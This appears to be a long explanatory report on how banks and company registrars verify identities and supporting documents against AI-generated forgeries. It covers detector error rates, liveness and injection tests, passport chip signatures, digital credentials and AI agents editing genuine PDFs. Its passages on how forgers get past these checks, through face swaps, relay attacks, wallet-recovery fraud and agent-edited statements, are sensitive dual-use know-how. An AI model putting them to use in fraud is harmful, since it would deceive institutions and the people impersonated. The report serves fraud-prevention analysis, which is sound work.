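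The figures are somewhat uncertain. GPT-5's false-alarm rate is based on eight rejections out of 136, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 3% and 11%. The four photographs of each card are also not independent. The researchers ran the general-purpose models in June 2026, and newer ones released since then may do better.

### Why both findings can hold

Vinogradov found flaws that an expert can see, while Das and colleagues found that software often accepts forgeries. Their findings differ partly because they examined different objects. The cards that fooled the detectors had a real plastic surface and layouts reconstructed from official references, with AI supplying the faces and text, so most of the more obvious mistakes Vinogradov found, like the bears, could not occur.

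The quality of the picture also matters as much as the card. An examiner needs the document itself to check ultraviolet ink or raised lettering. According to Das and colleagues, a flatbed scanner preserves microprinting, while a phone picture introduces blur, distortion and compression. Vinogradov writes that when the image is poor enough, neither a human nor an automatic examiner can reach a reliable conclusion. A registrar that accepts a blurry photograph loses most of the evidence Vinogradov relied on.

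Even with a sharp picture, detecting a forgery depends on what the software was trained on. Privacy law makes genuine identity documents hard to collect, so most public training sets consist of mock-ups without real security features. Of the sets that Das and colleagues audited, only one contains material from real documents, in the form of small patches. A detector trained on laminated paper copies has therefore had little exposure to real holograms.

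Vinogradov suspects from reported cases that some commercial platforms have a similar weakness because they still judge documents mainly by their general appearance. Among other measures, he suggests requiring a minimum resolution and a short video of the applicant tilting the card, so that a reviewer can see whether the hologram behaves properly. These would help, although an attacker can also try to inject a video.

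Detectors do far better when they are trained on the kind of document they will check. Das and colleagues cite a system that reached an average error of 3.1% on real identity cards from four Latin American countries after training on cards from only 50 people in each new country. But it was tested only against colour prints and pictures on screens. In competitions where the test documents differed from the training data, the equivalent errors were 11% and 22%.

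Evidence from live use is rarer and less reassuring. In another study that the survey covers, researchers applied a new method to 20,448 Canadian IDs and found 276 physical forgeries, of which the existing detectors had missed 222. The 276 are only the forgeries that the new method found, so the existing detectors' miss rate across all forgeries is unknown. The result shows that a system can run for some time without its operator knowing how many forgeries it accepts.

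### One hundred thousand applicants

Nearly everyone in a real population is honest, so a bank can reject more genuine documents than false ones. Suppose 100,000 people apply to open an account and 1% of them, or 1,000, submit a false document. With GPT-5's error rates at the ordinary cut-off, the bank would accept 37.14% of the false documents, or 371, and reject the other 629. It would also reject 5.88% of the 99,000 genuine documents, or 5,821.

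The bank has now turned away 6,450 applicants, about nine in ten of whom are honest. The table compares this with stricter cut-offs for the same model and with a system that only just meets NIST's limits.

| Setting | Missed-forgery rate | False-alarm rate | False documents accepted | Genuine documents rejected | Share of rejections that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, ordinary cut-off | 37.14% | 5.88% | 371 | 5,821 | 9.7% |
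| GPT-5, set to miss 10% | 10% | 26.47% | 100 | 26,205 | 3.3% |
| GPT-5, set to miss 1% | 1% | 78.24% | 10 | 77,458 | 1.3% |
| NIST's limits for documents | 10% | 10% | 100 | 9,900 | 8.3% |

None of the nine models would meet both of NIST's limits at once. GPT-5 came closest, but when it missed 10% of forgeries, it rejected more than a quarter of the genuine documents. A system that met both limits would turn away about 10,000 honest people while stopping 900 forgeries, which is why NIST also requires services to offer redress.

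In practice the bank would send many of the rejected applications to reviewers. At five minutes each, the 6,450 files in the first row would take about 540 hours, and the reviewers would see nine genuine documents for every forgery. They would not see the 371 forgeries that the software accepted. This process would reduce the share of false documents among accepted applicants from 1% to 0.4%.

These results depend heavily on the assumption that 1% of applicants are fraudsters. If one in ten were, more than half of the rejections at GPT-5's ordinary cut-off would be correct. If one in a thousand were, only about 1% would be. SentiLink's rate for synthetic fraud was about 0.5% in late 2025, so 1% is not obviously too low for a bank. Nobody has a comparable figure for company filings. A registrar that checks every director would probably reject many honest people with worn licences or bad cameras.

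### How commercial systems did in government tests

Banks don't usually buy research models, and vendors train their models on large private collections of documents. The best independent evidence about commercial products comes from the US Department of Homeland Security's Remote Identity Validation Rally (RIVR), which tested systems for checking documents, faces and liveness at a facility in Maryland.

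Document checks did worst. In tests between July 2025 and January 2026 on more than 2,000 identity documents from 24 states, nearly half of the systems performed no better than chance, according to Microblink's *Separating Signal from Noise* (2026). Microblink sells document checks and claims success in the same test, so it benefits when its competitors look bad. But the trade publication Biometric Update read the results the same way in *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*, and Das and colleagues saw similar results in three of their specialised detectors. A buyer would want the result for the individual system, because the average describes neither the good systems nor the bad ones.

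Face comparison did best. Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones* describes a test of 16 vendors' systems in which 1,632 volunteers took selfies on ordinary phones. Five systems met the test's goals, and ten met its lower thresholds.

Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that liveness detection performed better than document validation but far worse than matching. The department tested six active and twelve passive systems. The best, an active system from Identy.io, accepted none of the false faces, according to Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners*. The test used presentation attacks, so this result does not show how the product would handle an injected video.

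This ranking favors the woman who invented Anna Reyes. She passes face comparison, the strongest step, using her own face, and only the weakest step could catch her.

### Liveness checks against altered faces

NIST's 7% limit for false faces applies to each attempt. If each try were independent and had a 7% chance of success, a fraudster who tried ten times would succeed at least once about 52% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, since a system that has rejected a mask once may well reject it again. Still, a service loses much of its protection if it allows unlimited retries or doesn't notice the same device coming back. The fraudster can also try the same false face at another bank.

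Active checks ask the user to do something unpredictable, which is supposed to make live face swaps harder. In a live face swap, software replaces one person's face with another's while the video runs, and sudden movements can expose it. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (2026) tested this by adding random gestures to a passive detector in 108 sessions, some with genuine users and some with live face swaps. The gestures improved detection overall. Head turns and combinations of gestures appeared to help most, while facial expressions brought no clear gain. Covering part of the face did worse than no gesture against one of the face-swapping programs.

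NIST requires random requests when a human agent is on the call, and one of its two examples is moving an object between the camera and the face. That is close to the gesture that performed worst in the study, which is a good reason to test each gesture before relying on it. The result isn't grounds for dropping the request, because the study was small and tested software rather than human agents, who may notice things a detector misses.

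A fraudster may need only one photograph of a company director, and these are often easy to find. *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* (2026) cites work by Li and colleagues in which an animated face built from a single photograph passed representative commercial liveness checks. The same paper explores whether readings from a phone's motion sensors during a selfie could help detect an injected video, which might arrive without the small movements of a hand holding a phone. The tests used stand-ins for attacks, and the paper cautions that they were not a complete injection test.

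Some independent figures are available on detecting false document images that bypass the camera. In the DeepID Challenge, a 2025 research competition, 26 teams tried to detect digitally altered identity documents. The competition included a private set of 20,000 real documents. According to Das and colleagues, off-the-shelf detectors had average error rates of 24% to 31% on altered text and 37% to 58% on swapped faces, where random guessing would give 50%. Teams that built more elaborate systems did better, but none could reliably locate one careful type of text alteration.

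### Standards for injection attacks

NIST sets numerical limits for document checks, face matching and false faces shown to a camera. For injection, it requires controls and testing but sets no maximum error rate. Services must measure how many forged images they miss and report the result to the organisations that rely on them, if asked. NIST also recommends, but does not require, that the service authenticate the camera or the device.

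Europe has gone further on testing. CEN, a European standards body, approved *Biometric data injection attack detection* (CEN/TS 18099, 2024) for provisional use over an initial three years. A laboratory that follows it tries to inject false biometric data into a product and also tests the product with genuine users, so a vendor can't pass by rejecting everyone. The Swedish edition, SIS's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2026), leaves out presentation attacks, which a separate international standard (ISO/IEC 30107) covers. A product certified for one type of attack may not have been tested for the other, so a registrar buying remote verification should ask for both certificates.

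The European specification, CEN/TS 18099, has force mainly through the rules of ETSI, which sets European telecoms standards. ETSI's rules on identity checks for trust services, such as those that issue electronic signatures, require independent testing against the specification. At least one laboratory already sells these tests, and a global standard based on the specification should follow in 2027, according to Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026).

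The more direct solution would be a camera that cryptographically signs its pictures, so that a service could tell them from injected ones. Experts at the European Association for Biometrics think this is technically possible but unlikely to become mandatory soon, because many webcams and built-in cameras remain unprotected. Signing also would not reveal a forged card held in front of the camera.

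### Accounts opened with altered faces or documents

In 2024 the FBI and FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime bureau, warned the public and banks that criminals were using generative AI to alter or fabricate identity documents, including driver's licences, for bank, cheque and loan fraud.

The recorded cases are clearer for forged documents than for faked faces. The clearest is 404 Media's account at OKX, but a reporter opened it as a test. In February 2024 a United Nations panel of experts wrote to Nazarenko that North Korean IT workers had used OnlyFake's passports and licences to register on freelance sites, social networks and payment systems under false names, according to Antipov. Nazarenko refused to hand over the information the panel requested. OnlyFake's advertising included screenshots of accounts that customers had supposedly verified with its images, according to Indra,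 although a seller of forgeries is not a reliable source.

Vinogradov cites a September 2025 circular from the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's financial regulator, which describes criminals using face swaps and wholly synthetic faces against onboarding checks. He takes it as evidence that some deepfakes or manipulated documents have got through, but does not name a bank or say how many accounts were involved. This shows that the threat is real, but not how common it is or how often it succeeds.

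Some fake IDs never go through a verification system and only have to convince the person who sees them. For example, Das and colleagues cite reports that Kimsuky, a North Korean hacking group, used generative AI to make fake South Korean military IDs and put them in emails to people in the defence sector.

None of these cases involves a company register. Cox mentions that an OnlyFake customer might have wanted a fake British passport to incorporate a company overseas. It would have cost $15, which is less than many filing fees.

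## Checking with the issuer: chips, digital credentials and official records

Camera checks rely on how a document looks in a picture, so they get harder as forgers make better pictures. A registrar or bank can instead rely on the issuer, such as the passport office or licensing agency that created the document. It can ask whether the applicant's details match the issuer's records, or check a digital signature, a piece of data that only the issuer can produce but anyone can verify.

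A digital signature depends on a pair of mathematically linked keys. The issuer signs with a private key, which it keeps secret, and publishes the matching public key. If someone changes a single character of the signed data, the signature no longer matches. An image model can draw a realistic passport for Anna Reyes, but it cannot produce a valid signature without the issuer's private key.

### Reading a passport chip

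Most modern passports contain a contactless chip that an ordinary phone can read. Suppose the bank asks Reyes for her passport when she applies for Larkfield's account. She photographs the page with her details, and the app uses the coded lines at the bottom to unlock the chip. *Crossing Borders* (2008), a study of European passports, explains that this step stops people from reading a passport without the holder's knowledge. But the study also points out that anyone who knows those lines can unlock the chip, so the step does not show who is reading it.

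The chip then sends Reyes's name, date of birth, passport number and a digital copy of her portrait, along with a signed list of short codes calculated from each piece of data. The bank's software recalculates the codes, compares them with the list and checks the signature. ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency that sets passport standards, calls this passive authentication. It confirms that the issuing state put the information on the chip and that nobody has changed it since.

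The bank also needs to know that the signing key belongs to a real passport office. Each country has a top-level key, which it uses to sign certificates for the keys that sign individual passports. The bank's software follows this chain from Reyes's passport up to the country's key, which the bank must already have from a trusted source. A forger could create new keys and sign a false passport with them, but the chain would not lead to any country key the bank holds. Software that accepts any certificate supplied with the chip, without this check, would miss the forgery.

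A country can withdraw a signing certificate, for example after a security breach, so the software needs an up-to-date list of withdrawn certificates. According to *A Survey of System Security in Contactless Electronic Passports* (2010), fetching that list is the only part of passive authentication that needs an internet connection.

The same survey warns that passive authentication doesn't stop someone from copying the data to another chip. A dishonest clerk who reads Reyes's chip once has her name, her portrait and a valid signature. ICAO's technical standard therefore has separate tests for whether the chip is genuine. In active authentication, the reader sends a random number and the chip signs it with a private key that never leaves the chip. A copy lacks this key, and a recorded answer won't work again because the number changes each time. The matching public key is part of the data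 that the state signed, so a forger can't substitute another. Chip authentication also detects copies, by having the chip and reader agree on an encryption key that only the genuine chip can calculate.

These tests are optional for the issuing state. If a passport doesn't support any of them, the bank can establish that the data is genuine but not that Reyes has the passport with her. A border officer holding the booklet can compensate for this, but a bank receives only what the phone sends.

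Finally, software compares Reyes's face with the portrait from the chip. The state has signed that portrait file, so the bank no longer has to judge whether someone has altered a photograph on a plastic card. The woman who invented Anna Reyes would fail here, because no passport office has signed a chip with her face and that name. But a stranger with the real Reyes's stolen passport would pass the signature and chip tests, so only the face checks could stop him.

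Driving licences can work the same way. The international standard for machine-readable licences (ISO, 2017) includes passive and active authentication. Most US licences have a printed barcode instead of a chip, so a filing office that asks for a licence usually has to judge it from a picture.

### Digital credentials for people

A digital credential is a statement about a person or company, signed by its issuer, that software can verify. On a phone it works much like a passport chip. The phone creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one in secure hardware. The issuer signs the holder's details together with the phone's public key. Each time a bank asks for the credential, the phone signs that new request with its private key, which shows that it is the phone the issuer approved.

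The holder can also reveal only some of the details. Because the issuer signs a separate digital fingerprint for each detail, software can verify Reyes's name and date of birth without receiving her address. A photograph of a licence shows everything printed on it, and a thief who breaks into the bank's files can reuse the photograph.

Mobile driving licences follow an international standard, ISO/IEC 18013-5, that uses this design. Several US states issue them, and airport security officers accept them at many checkpoints. Online use is newer, and ISO published its first specification for it in 2024. A state filing office would need software that accepts licences from every state where founders live, and another method for founders whose states don't issue them.

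The European Union has a more ambitious plan. By 24 December 2026, every member state must offer a digital identity wallet, a phone app that will hold digital versions of identity cards, driving licences, education records and other documents. Only three of the 27 countries had delivered one by mid-September, according to Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026). On 2 December Gatis Ozols, a senior official at Latvia's digital ministry, said that practically no country would meet the deadline. Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026) reports that the European Commission is still working on the certification requirements. A country can release an app before the final rules exist, which may explain why the two counts differ.

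The wallet will be optional for residents. A registrar therefore can't rely on it alone, even after every country has one.

### Digital credentials for companies

A passport or personal wallet can identify Reyes, but it can't show that she is authorized to act for Larkfield Pumps. A company credential can help show this.

The Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) is a 20-character code that identifies a company in financial transactions. GLEIF, a foundation set up by the Financial Stability Board in 2014, manages the system. The codes are public, so anyone can quote Larkfield's. The verifiable LEI (vLEI) is a signed version. GLEIF's *Get a vLEI* explains that a company with an LEI applies to an approved issuer, which issues a credential for the company and then credentials for people in official roles.

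If Reyes had one of these credentials as president, she could sign the bank's application with it. The bank could then follow the chain of signatures from her to Larkfield, then to the issuer and GLEIF. A forged board resolution could not replace the credential. However, the credential would not show that Larkfield's bylaws require a second signature on loans, or whether someone is paying her to be a front director.

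LEIs are well established in finance but rare among companies in general. There were more than 3.1 million active LEIs on 30 June 2026, according to GLEIF's *The Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) in Q2 2026* (2026). Qichacha, a Chinese business-information platform, lists more than 500 million legal entities, so probably fewer than one in a hundred legal entities has an LEI. A company must renew its LEI every year, and the issuer rechecks its details at renewal. The overall renewal rate was 57.1%, so many records are out of date or at risk of becoming so.

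The signed version, the vLEI, is at a much earlier stage. In GLEIF's *Annual Report 2025*, the chair and chief executive describe six new vLEI issuers, all in the Asia-Pacific region, 110 entries to a series of hackathons, and several pilot projects, but they do not mention how many companies hold a vLEI. The European Banking Authority ran a pilot with a single issuer in 2024–2025, according to NordLEI's *Global vLEI requalified as QVI under new identity following rebrand*. None of this shows that banks routinely use vLEIs to open accounts.

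The proposed European Business Wallet would give companies a similar tool with legal backing. They would use it to prove their identity, exchange authenticated documents and deal with public authorities in any member state. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) sets out the position member states took in June 2026 on the Commission's proposal of 19 November 2025. EU lawmakers approved an amended draft in September, according to MLex's *European Business Wallets plan gets first Parliament approval* (2026). EU leaders wanted a final agreement before the end of the year, but Parliament and the member states do not appear to have announced one by early December.

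Member states have asked for stricter controls on the firms that provide these wallets. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes for digital wallets to streamline cross-border business verification* reports that their version raises the threshold for authorising a provider and gives authorities up to 60 days, instead of 30, to review an application. Actions taken through the wallet would generally have the same legal effect as paper ones, but national procedures would still apply.

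According to a comment in the Council of the EU's *European Business Wallets (Presidency compromise text ST 5938/26)* (2026), several governments also insisted during the negotiations that the wallet must not affect the role of business registers as authentic sources. This makes sense legally, but it means a company credential can be no more reliable than the register behind it. LEI issuers also check a company's details mainly against its register. If a stranger hijacked Larkfield's record and made himself president, an issuer that checked his claim against the register would find his name there. It could then give him a valid credential, and the bank would have more reason to trust him.

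### Looking up the issuer's records

A direct lookup sends the applicant's details to the authority that holds the original record. The reply is often just a match or a mismatch, which protects the privacy of the people on record. For example, a motor vehicle agency can confirm that a licence number belongs to someone with a given name and date of birth. In countries with a population register, such as Estonia and the Nordic countries, an authorised user may also be able to confirm an address or learn that the person has died.

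A match proves that the record exists and that the applicant knows what is in it. Requiring one exposes some invented people. The US Social Security Administration offers banks a service that checks whether a name, date of birth and Social Security number belong together, which would expose the mismatch between Anna Reyes's invented name and the child's number. A forged licence with a random number would fail a lookup with the licensing agency, even if no image detector flagged its picture.

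But a thief who has copied the real Reyes's details will also pass, unless the issuer compares a live picture with the photograph on file. Some countries, including Australia, have services that do this. These services again need a liveness check, because without one the issuer would be comparing its photograph with whatever image the thief supplied.

Lookups can also cause trouble for honest applicants. A woman who has changed her surname may appear under the old one in the tax register, and a clerk may have mistyped a date of birth decades ago. Foreign directors are a bigger problem for company registers, because a registrar often has no access to records in the director's home country.

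Looking a document up in official records is often the only good way to check whether it has been reported lost or stolen. The signature on a passport chip stays valid after the owner reports the passport missing, and the list of withdrawn certificates covers the keys that sign passports rather than individual passports. Interpol has a database of lost and stolen travel documents, but it is mainly for police and border agencies, and a company registrar or bank can't normally search it.

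### How genuine credentials end up in the wrong hands

None of the following failures requires breaking a signature. Das and colleagues note that a chip is vulnerable to a relay attack, in which the attacker passes messages between the reader and a genuine chip somewhere else. The chip passes each test because it is genuine. Someone must have the passport at the other end, so a relay would suit a thief or a person who rents out their identity. The bank's main defence is to compare the applicant's face with the signed portrait.

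A passport office can also sign something false. Das and colleagues describe such failures as rare but potentially systemic, since everyone who relies on the issuer accepts its mistakes. An applicant might use a forged birth certificate to get a genuine passport in an invented name. An applicant might also submit a morph, a portrait that blends two people's faces so that both match it. If the office accepts and signs the picture, both people can use the passport. Generative AI could help make both the forged certificate and the morph. Offices that take the photograph themselves avoid the problem of morphs.

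A thief who steals the phone holding Reyes's digital credential still needs her PIN, fingerprint or face to use the wallet, and the issuer can revoke the credential once she reports the theft. He has more to gain from the recovery process, which every wallet needs because people often lose their phones. If a help desk will move the wallet to a new phone for anyone who answers a few personal questions or sounds like Reyes on a call, the thief can have her credential issued to his own device, where it will pass every cryptographic test. A cloned voice could help him, though a patient caller with her stolen details might not need one.

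Recovery should therefore be about as strict as the original enrolment, for instance by requiring a new chip reading and face check. This is inconvenient for someone who has lost both her phone and her passport. Notifying the holder at an old contact address and waiting a day before the new wallet can sign anything important would give her a chance to object.

### Applicants without a chip

Some applicants have no passport, some have a phone that can't read passport chips, and some have a chip that no longer works. Roughly half of Americans have a passport, so a US filing office that preferred chips would have to offer a large share of founders another way to verify their identity. GOV.UK One Login, the British government's sign-in service, reads passport chips but also accepts photographs of driving licences.

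Fraudsters can also use the camera route, and they will if the chip would expose them. In the earlier example of camera checks, 1,000 of the 100,000 applicants submit a false document. Suppose that all 1,000 use the camera route, that honest applicants use a chip if they can, and that the camera route only just meets NIST's limits, so it accepts 10% of false documents and rejects 10% of genuine ones.

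| Honest applicants who use the camera route | False documents accepted | Genuine documents rejected | Share of rejections that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (99,000) | 100 | 9,900 | 8.3% |
| Half (49,500) | 100 | 4,950 | 15.4% |
| 15% (14,850) | 100 | 1,485 | 37.7% |

A bank that adds chip reading and changes nothing else makes verification easier for honest customers, but it still accepts the same number of false documents.

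The benefit is less work for reviewers. When everyone uses the camera, reviewers have 10,800 rejected files to check, which takes 900 hours at five minutes each. When only 15% of honest applicants use it, they have 2,385 files, which takes about 200 hours. More than a third of those files are forgeries, so a reviewer is less likely to approve one out of habit. The bank could use the time saved to ask everyone on the camera route for a lookup or a branch visit, which might reduce the 100 forgeries that the camera check misses.

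The 15% and 50% are illustrative, and some fraudsters would not know which route to choose. A registrar can get its own figures by recording which route each applicant used and why any chip reading failed, then comparing fraud rates between the routes. A single figure for "verified directors" would hide the difference between routes.

### Dependence on public-key cryptography

Chips, wallets and vLEIs all depend on the assumption that nobody can work out a private key from the public one. RSA, a common signature method, shows why this is plausible. A toy version has the public numbers 33 and 3 and the private number 7. To sign a fingerprint of 4, the issuer calculates 4⁷ = 16,384, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16. Anyone can check the signature by calculating 16³ = 4,096 and dividing by 33, which leaves a remainder of 4, the original fingerprint.

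A forger needs the 7, which is easy to find once he notices that 33 is 3 × 11. Real RSA uses numbers of 600 digits or more, and no publicly known method can factor one that large on today's computers. Many passports and most phone credentials instead use a method based on elliptic curves, which relies on a different problem that also appears to be hard. Nobody has proved that either problem has no shortcut.

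This became a practical concern in December 2026, when Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at each company had found flaws in the mathematics behind some of the methods that keep the internet secure. They found the flaws while testing unreleased models. The companies did not name any algorithm and are not publishing their methods. They say the findings are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards, newer algorithms that NIST chose because they should resist quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their systems to these standards by the first half of 2027.

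A registrar cannot tell from the statement whether passport or wallet signatures are affected. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) concludes that the statement strongly suggests no general collapse of cryptography is imminent. The statement reports no attack on any identity system, so a bank that switched from chip reading to photographs today would replace a possible weakness with a proven one.

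A broken signature method would still be worse than a weak image detector, which catches some forgeries. A forger who worked out a country's private key could sign any number of false passports that would all pass. With that key, the woman who invented Anna Reyes could put her own face on a chip and get through the whole process. Working out the key inside one chip would do less damage, because it would only let someone copy that passport.

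How quickly issuers could recover depends on where the credential is stored. They can send a new credential to a phone over the internet, once the phone and the bank's software support the new algorithm. Many passports last ten years and their holders can't update the chips, so a passport issued in 2026 could still be in use in 2036 with its original signature. Post-quantum signatures are also larger, which matters on a small, slow chip. One of the smaller options takes up 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for a common elliptic-curve signature.

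Until countries replace the old passports, lookups could cover part of the gap. An issuer that still has the original record can compare it with the data on a suspicious chip, even if the chip's signature can no longer be trusted. The lookup needs a secure connection, which also relies on cryptography, but two organisations can upgrade a connection much faster than a country can replace its passports. The switch to post-quantum cryptography has some industry support. In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), Amazon, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and Oracle joined the two AI companies in backing the US government's call to switch as soon as possible.

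For now, a registrar or bank mostly needs to keep records. It should know which algorithms its verification supplier accepts, and be able to stop accepting one without shutting down the whole service. It should also record when it checked each document and which algorithm the signature used. If an algorithm fails in 2028, the registrar or bank could then find the directors whose verification relied on it and ask only them to verify again.

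## Reviewing a company's supporting documents

A passport chip or digital credential can help establish who Anna Reyes is, but most of the other documents Larkfield Pumps sends to a bank have no signature that software can verify, so someone has to decide whether to believe a bank statement, invoice or board resolution that arrives as a PDF or photograph.

### What each paper should prove

Registrars generally ask for the fewest documents. In US states where the filing office's role is ministerial, it may require only a completed form and a fee. Formation agents, which set up companies for clients, typically ask for identification and proof of address for the directors and owners. Banks ask for the most, because they must also find out what the company does and who may act for it.

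| Paper | What it should prove | Who writes it | Who can confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of address, such as a utility bill or lease | The person or company uses that address | A utility or landlord | The utility or landlord, though many won't answer a stranger |
| Bank statement | The applicant has the account, and money moves through it | A bank | That bank, with the customer's consent |
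| Invoice or contract | The company trades, and with whom | The company or its supplier | The other party to the deal |
| Certificate of incorporation or good standing | The state registered the company, or the company has kept up its filings and taxes | A state office | The company register |
| Board resolution | The directors authorised someone to act | The company | The other directors |

A certificate is the easiest of these documents to confirm because the state office holds the original record. Larkfield writes its own board resolutions, which makes them the hardest. The bank can only ask the other directors, using contact details that did not come from Reyes.

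A genuine document may also prove less than it seems to. A real electricity bill shows that someone pays for power at an address, but not that anyone makes pumps there.

### Editing a PDF with an AI agent

A PDF consists largely of instructions for drawing a page, such as which characters to print, in which typeface and where. An image model that forges a bank statement produces a picture of one, and may get the small print wrong, as image models did with identity cards. An AI agent, a model that can operate software tools by itself, can instead edit the text inside a genuine file to change the customer's details, leaving the bank's original logo, layout and transaction history in place.

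*Agents That Edit Documents* (September 2026), by Simiao Ren and eight co-authors, showed that coding agents can make requested edits to real financial PDFs. Forgers don't need an agent for this, since anyone can alter a PDF medical certificate in minutes with a free editor, as El Jakani, Rhazi and colleagues (2026) point out in *TrustPaper for forged PDF with Issuer Fingerprints*. An agent mainly saves labour when a forger wants dozens of files from different issuers, all in the same false name.

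### What three loan reviewers noticed

*Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?* (Ren, Shen and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether people who check supporting documents for a living would notice AI edits. The test started with 47 genuine PDFs that 12 banks, brokerages, card issuers, employers and payroll providers had issued to one consenting person. AI agents replaced that person's name, address and identifying numbers with those of three invented applicants, producing 134 forged files. They left all amounts, dates and balances unchanged.

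In some files, the account number in the summary no longer matched the one in the details, and some applicants had different taxpayer numbers on different forms. The researchers knew about these mismatches and left them in so the reviewers would have something to find.

The three reviewers were freelancers with experience in loan processing or underwriting, the work of deciding whether to approve a loan. Each received one applicant's files, with instructions to do an ordinary review, which included raising any concerns about authenticity. Nobody told them that anyone had altered the files. They marked each file as clear, suspicious or lacking information, and explained why. One reviewer skipped two files, which left 132 judgements.

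The reviewers marked 115 files as clear. Ren and colleagues checked the reviewers' reasons for not clearing the other 17 against the genuine originals, and found that in 14 cases (10.6% of all judgements) the reviewer had noticed something the agents had changed. Two of those 14 judgements were requests for more information, so reviewers called a file suspicious for a valid reason only 12 times. In the other three of the 17 cases, they doubted something genuine: a large transfer from a maturing deposit, a brokerage account with a zero balance, and tax amounts of less than a dollar.

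All 14 valid concerns were about numbers that did not match or accounts that no longer linked up. The reviewers did best when the contradictory details were in the same file.

| What contradicted the forged file | Judgements | Concerns that traced to a real edit |
|---|---|---|
| The file itself | 23 | 9 (39.1%) |
| Only other files from the same applicant | 78 | 5 (6.4%) |
| Nothing | 31 | 0 (0%) |

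Looking for visual flaws did not help. In seven of the valid judgements on savings statements, reviewers also complained of cropped transactions or an uneven background, but the genuine statements have the same shaded bands. Nobody mentioned that some pay stubs still had the original holder's name in their bookmarks, although the reviewers' software may not have displayed bookmarks.

The percentages are rough. Each of the three reviewers saw a different package, so nobody can separate a reviewer's skill from the difficulty of the files. Reviewers were paid $25 or $30 for a task advertised as taking one to three hours, or one to four minutes a file. A lender with its own money at stake might check the files more carefully. After reporting a labelling mistake, one reviewer changed 18 judgements from suspicious to clear, so the results depend on accepting that correction.

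The study included no genuine files, so it can't show how often the reviewers would have doubted an honest applicant. The 39.1%, 6.4% and 0% may also partly reflect the type of document, since most of the files without a contradiction were credit card statements. All the files were personal financial records, with no invoices, utility bills or board resolutions.

Ren and colleagues also have a commercial interest through their link to Scam AI, which sells software for detecting forged documents and benefits if human reviewers look unreliable. But the zero in the last row is easy to explain without bias. If an edit leaves the layout untouched and nothing contradicts the new name, a careful reviewer has little to notice.

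### Why detectors trained on photographs do poorly on documents

Software might find traces that people miss, but researchers trained many leading forgery detectors on photographs. In *AIForge-Doc*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested how well three detectors handle AI edits to business documents. They used two AI image editors to change one field, such as a price, date or phone number, in each of 4,061 real receipts and forms. Each edit cost about one cent and took less than a second. Four other image models failed in all 320 attempts.

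The researchers then ran the detectors, without retraining them, on 812 of the forgeries and the 812 originals. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen forgery as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine document. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

TruFor, a general detector of altered images, scored 0.751, compared with the 0.96 its developers reported on a standard set of photographs. DocTamper, trained on documents altered with older editing methods, fell from 0.98 on its own test set to 0.563. GPT-4o, an older general-purpose model, scored 0.509. Newer models may do better, but forgers also have newer tools, and Scam AI now offers a second set of 3,066 forgeries made with OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.

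Detectors perform poorly partly because a forger needs to change very little of a document. *DocForge-Bench* (Zhao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 detectors on eight collections of altered images, mostly documents. Alterations covered 0.27% to 4.17% of the pixels, compared with 10% to 30% in the standard photograph collections. The better detectors still tended to give altered pixels higher scores than genuine ones, but the usual cut-off of 0.5 no longer separated the two. At that setting, the detectors located almost none of the altered text correctly.

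This part of the problem is partly fixable. In the cases that Zhao and colleagues examined, choosing a new cut-off from only ten sample documents closed 39% to 55% of the gap between the detectors' actual performance and the best any cut-off could give. A bank could do the same with its own files. Even so, none of the 14 detectors worked reliably on varied documents as supplied, and the researchers say their collections predate editing with generative AI. (One collection does include AI-replaced text, on mock identity cards.)

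Another reason detectors miss fake documents is that much of a page is blank. Fu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Natural Images*, used the same models to generate fakes of 545 photographed documents and 545 ordinary photographs. They set each detector's cut-off to accept 95% of genuine images. The strongest detector caught 73% of the fake photographs but only 59% of the fake documents.

Detectors commonly examine a square from the centre of an image, which on a letter may be empty paper. Image models tend to leave clearer traces around the edges of printed characters. When Fu and colleagues gave the strongest detector the parts of the page with the most text, it caught 63% of the fakes, compared with 45% when it examined parts with no text.

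As with identity documents, most flags would be false alarms. If 1% of the supporting documents a bank received were AI-generated, and a detector caught 59% of them but also flagged 5% of the genuine ones, only about one flag in nine would be correct.

Finally, some detectors look for inconsistencies in camera noise, but a downloaded bank statement has no camera noise. Fu and colleagues' larger benchmark, AIGDoc, has 17 tests that mix genuine documents with AI-generated or AI-edited ones in equal numbers, so guessing would score 50%. Two of the tests use images of born-digital documents, which are created on a computer rather than photographed.

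| Detector | Average accuracy over 17 tests | Born-digital, edited with Qwen-Image-Edit | Born-digital, edited with Nano Banana 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROBE, the best existing detector | 70.2% | 39.1% | 36.1% |
| SICA, built to cover document forgery as well as other fakes | 53.7% | 8.3% | 50.9% |
| The researchers' own, trained on photographed documents | 85.3% | 65.6% | 50.0% |

The researchers' detector owes only part of its lead over PROBE to training on documents. When trained on ordinary photographs instead, it averaged 79.1%, so the documents added about six percentage points. The benefit did not carry over to born-digital files, where the version trained on photographs did better on the Qwen-Image-Edit test, at 75.4%. A bank that buys a detector should therefore ask for separate results on downloaded PDFs and phone pictures, since a detector with a good average can still do no better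 than chance on one of them.

All of these benchmarks use images. The agents in the reviewer study changed text inside the PDF, so an image of the resulting page contains no AI-generated pixels. A detector that looks for traces of an image model would therefore miss these changes.

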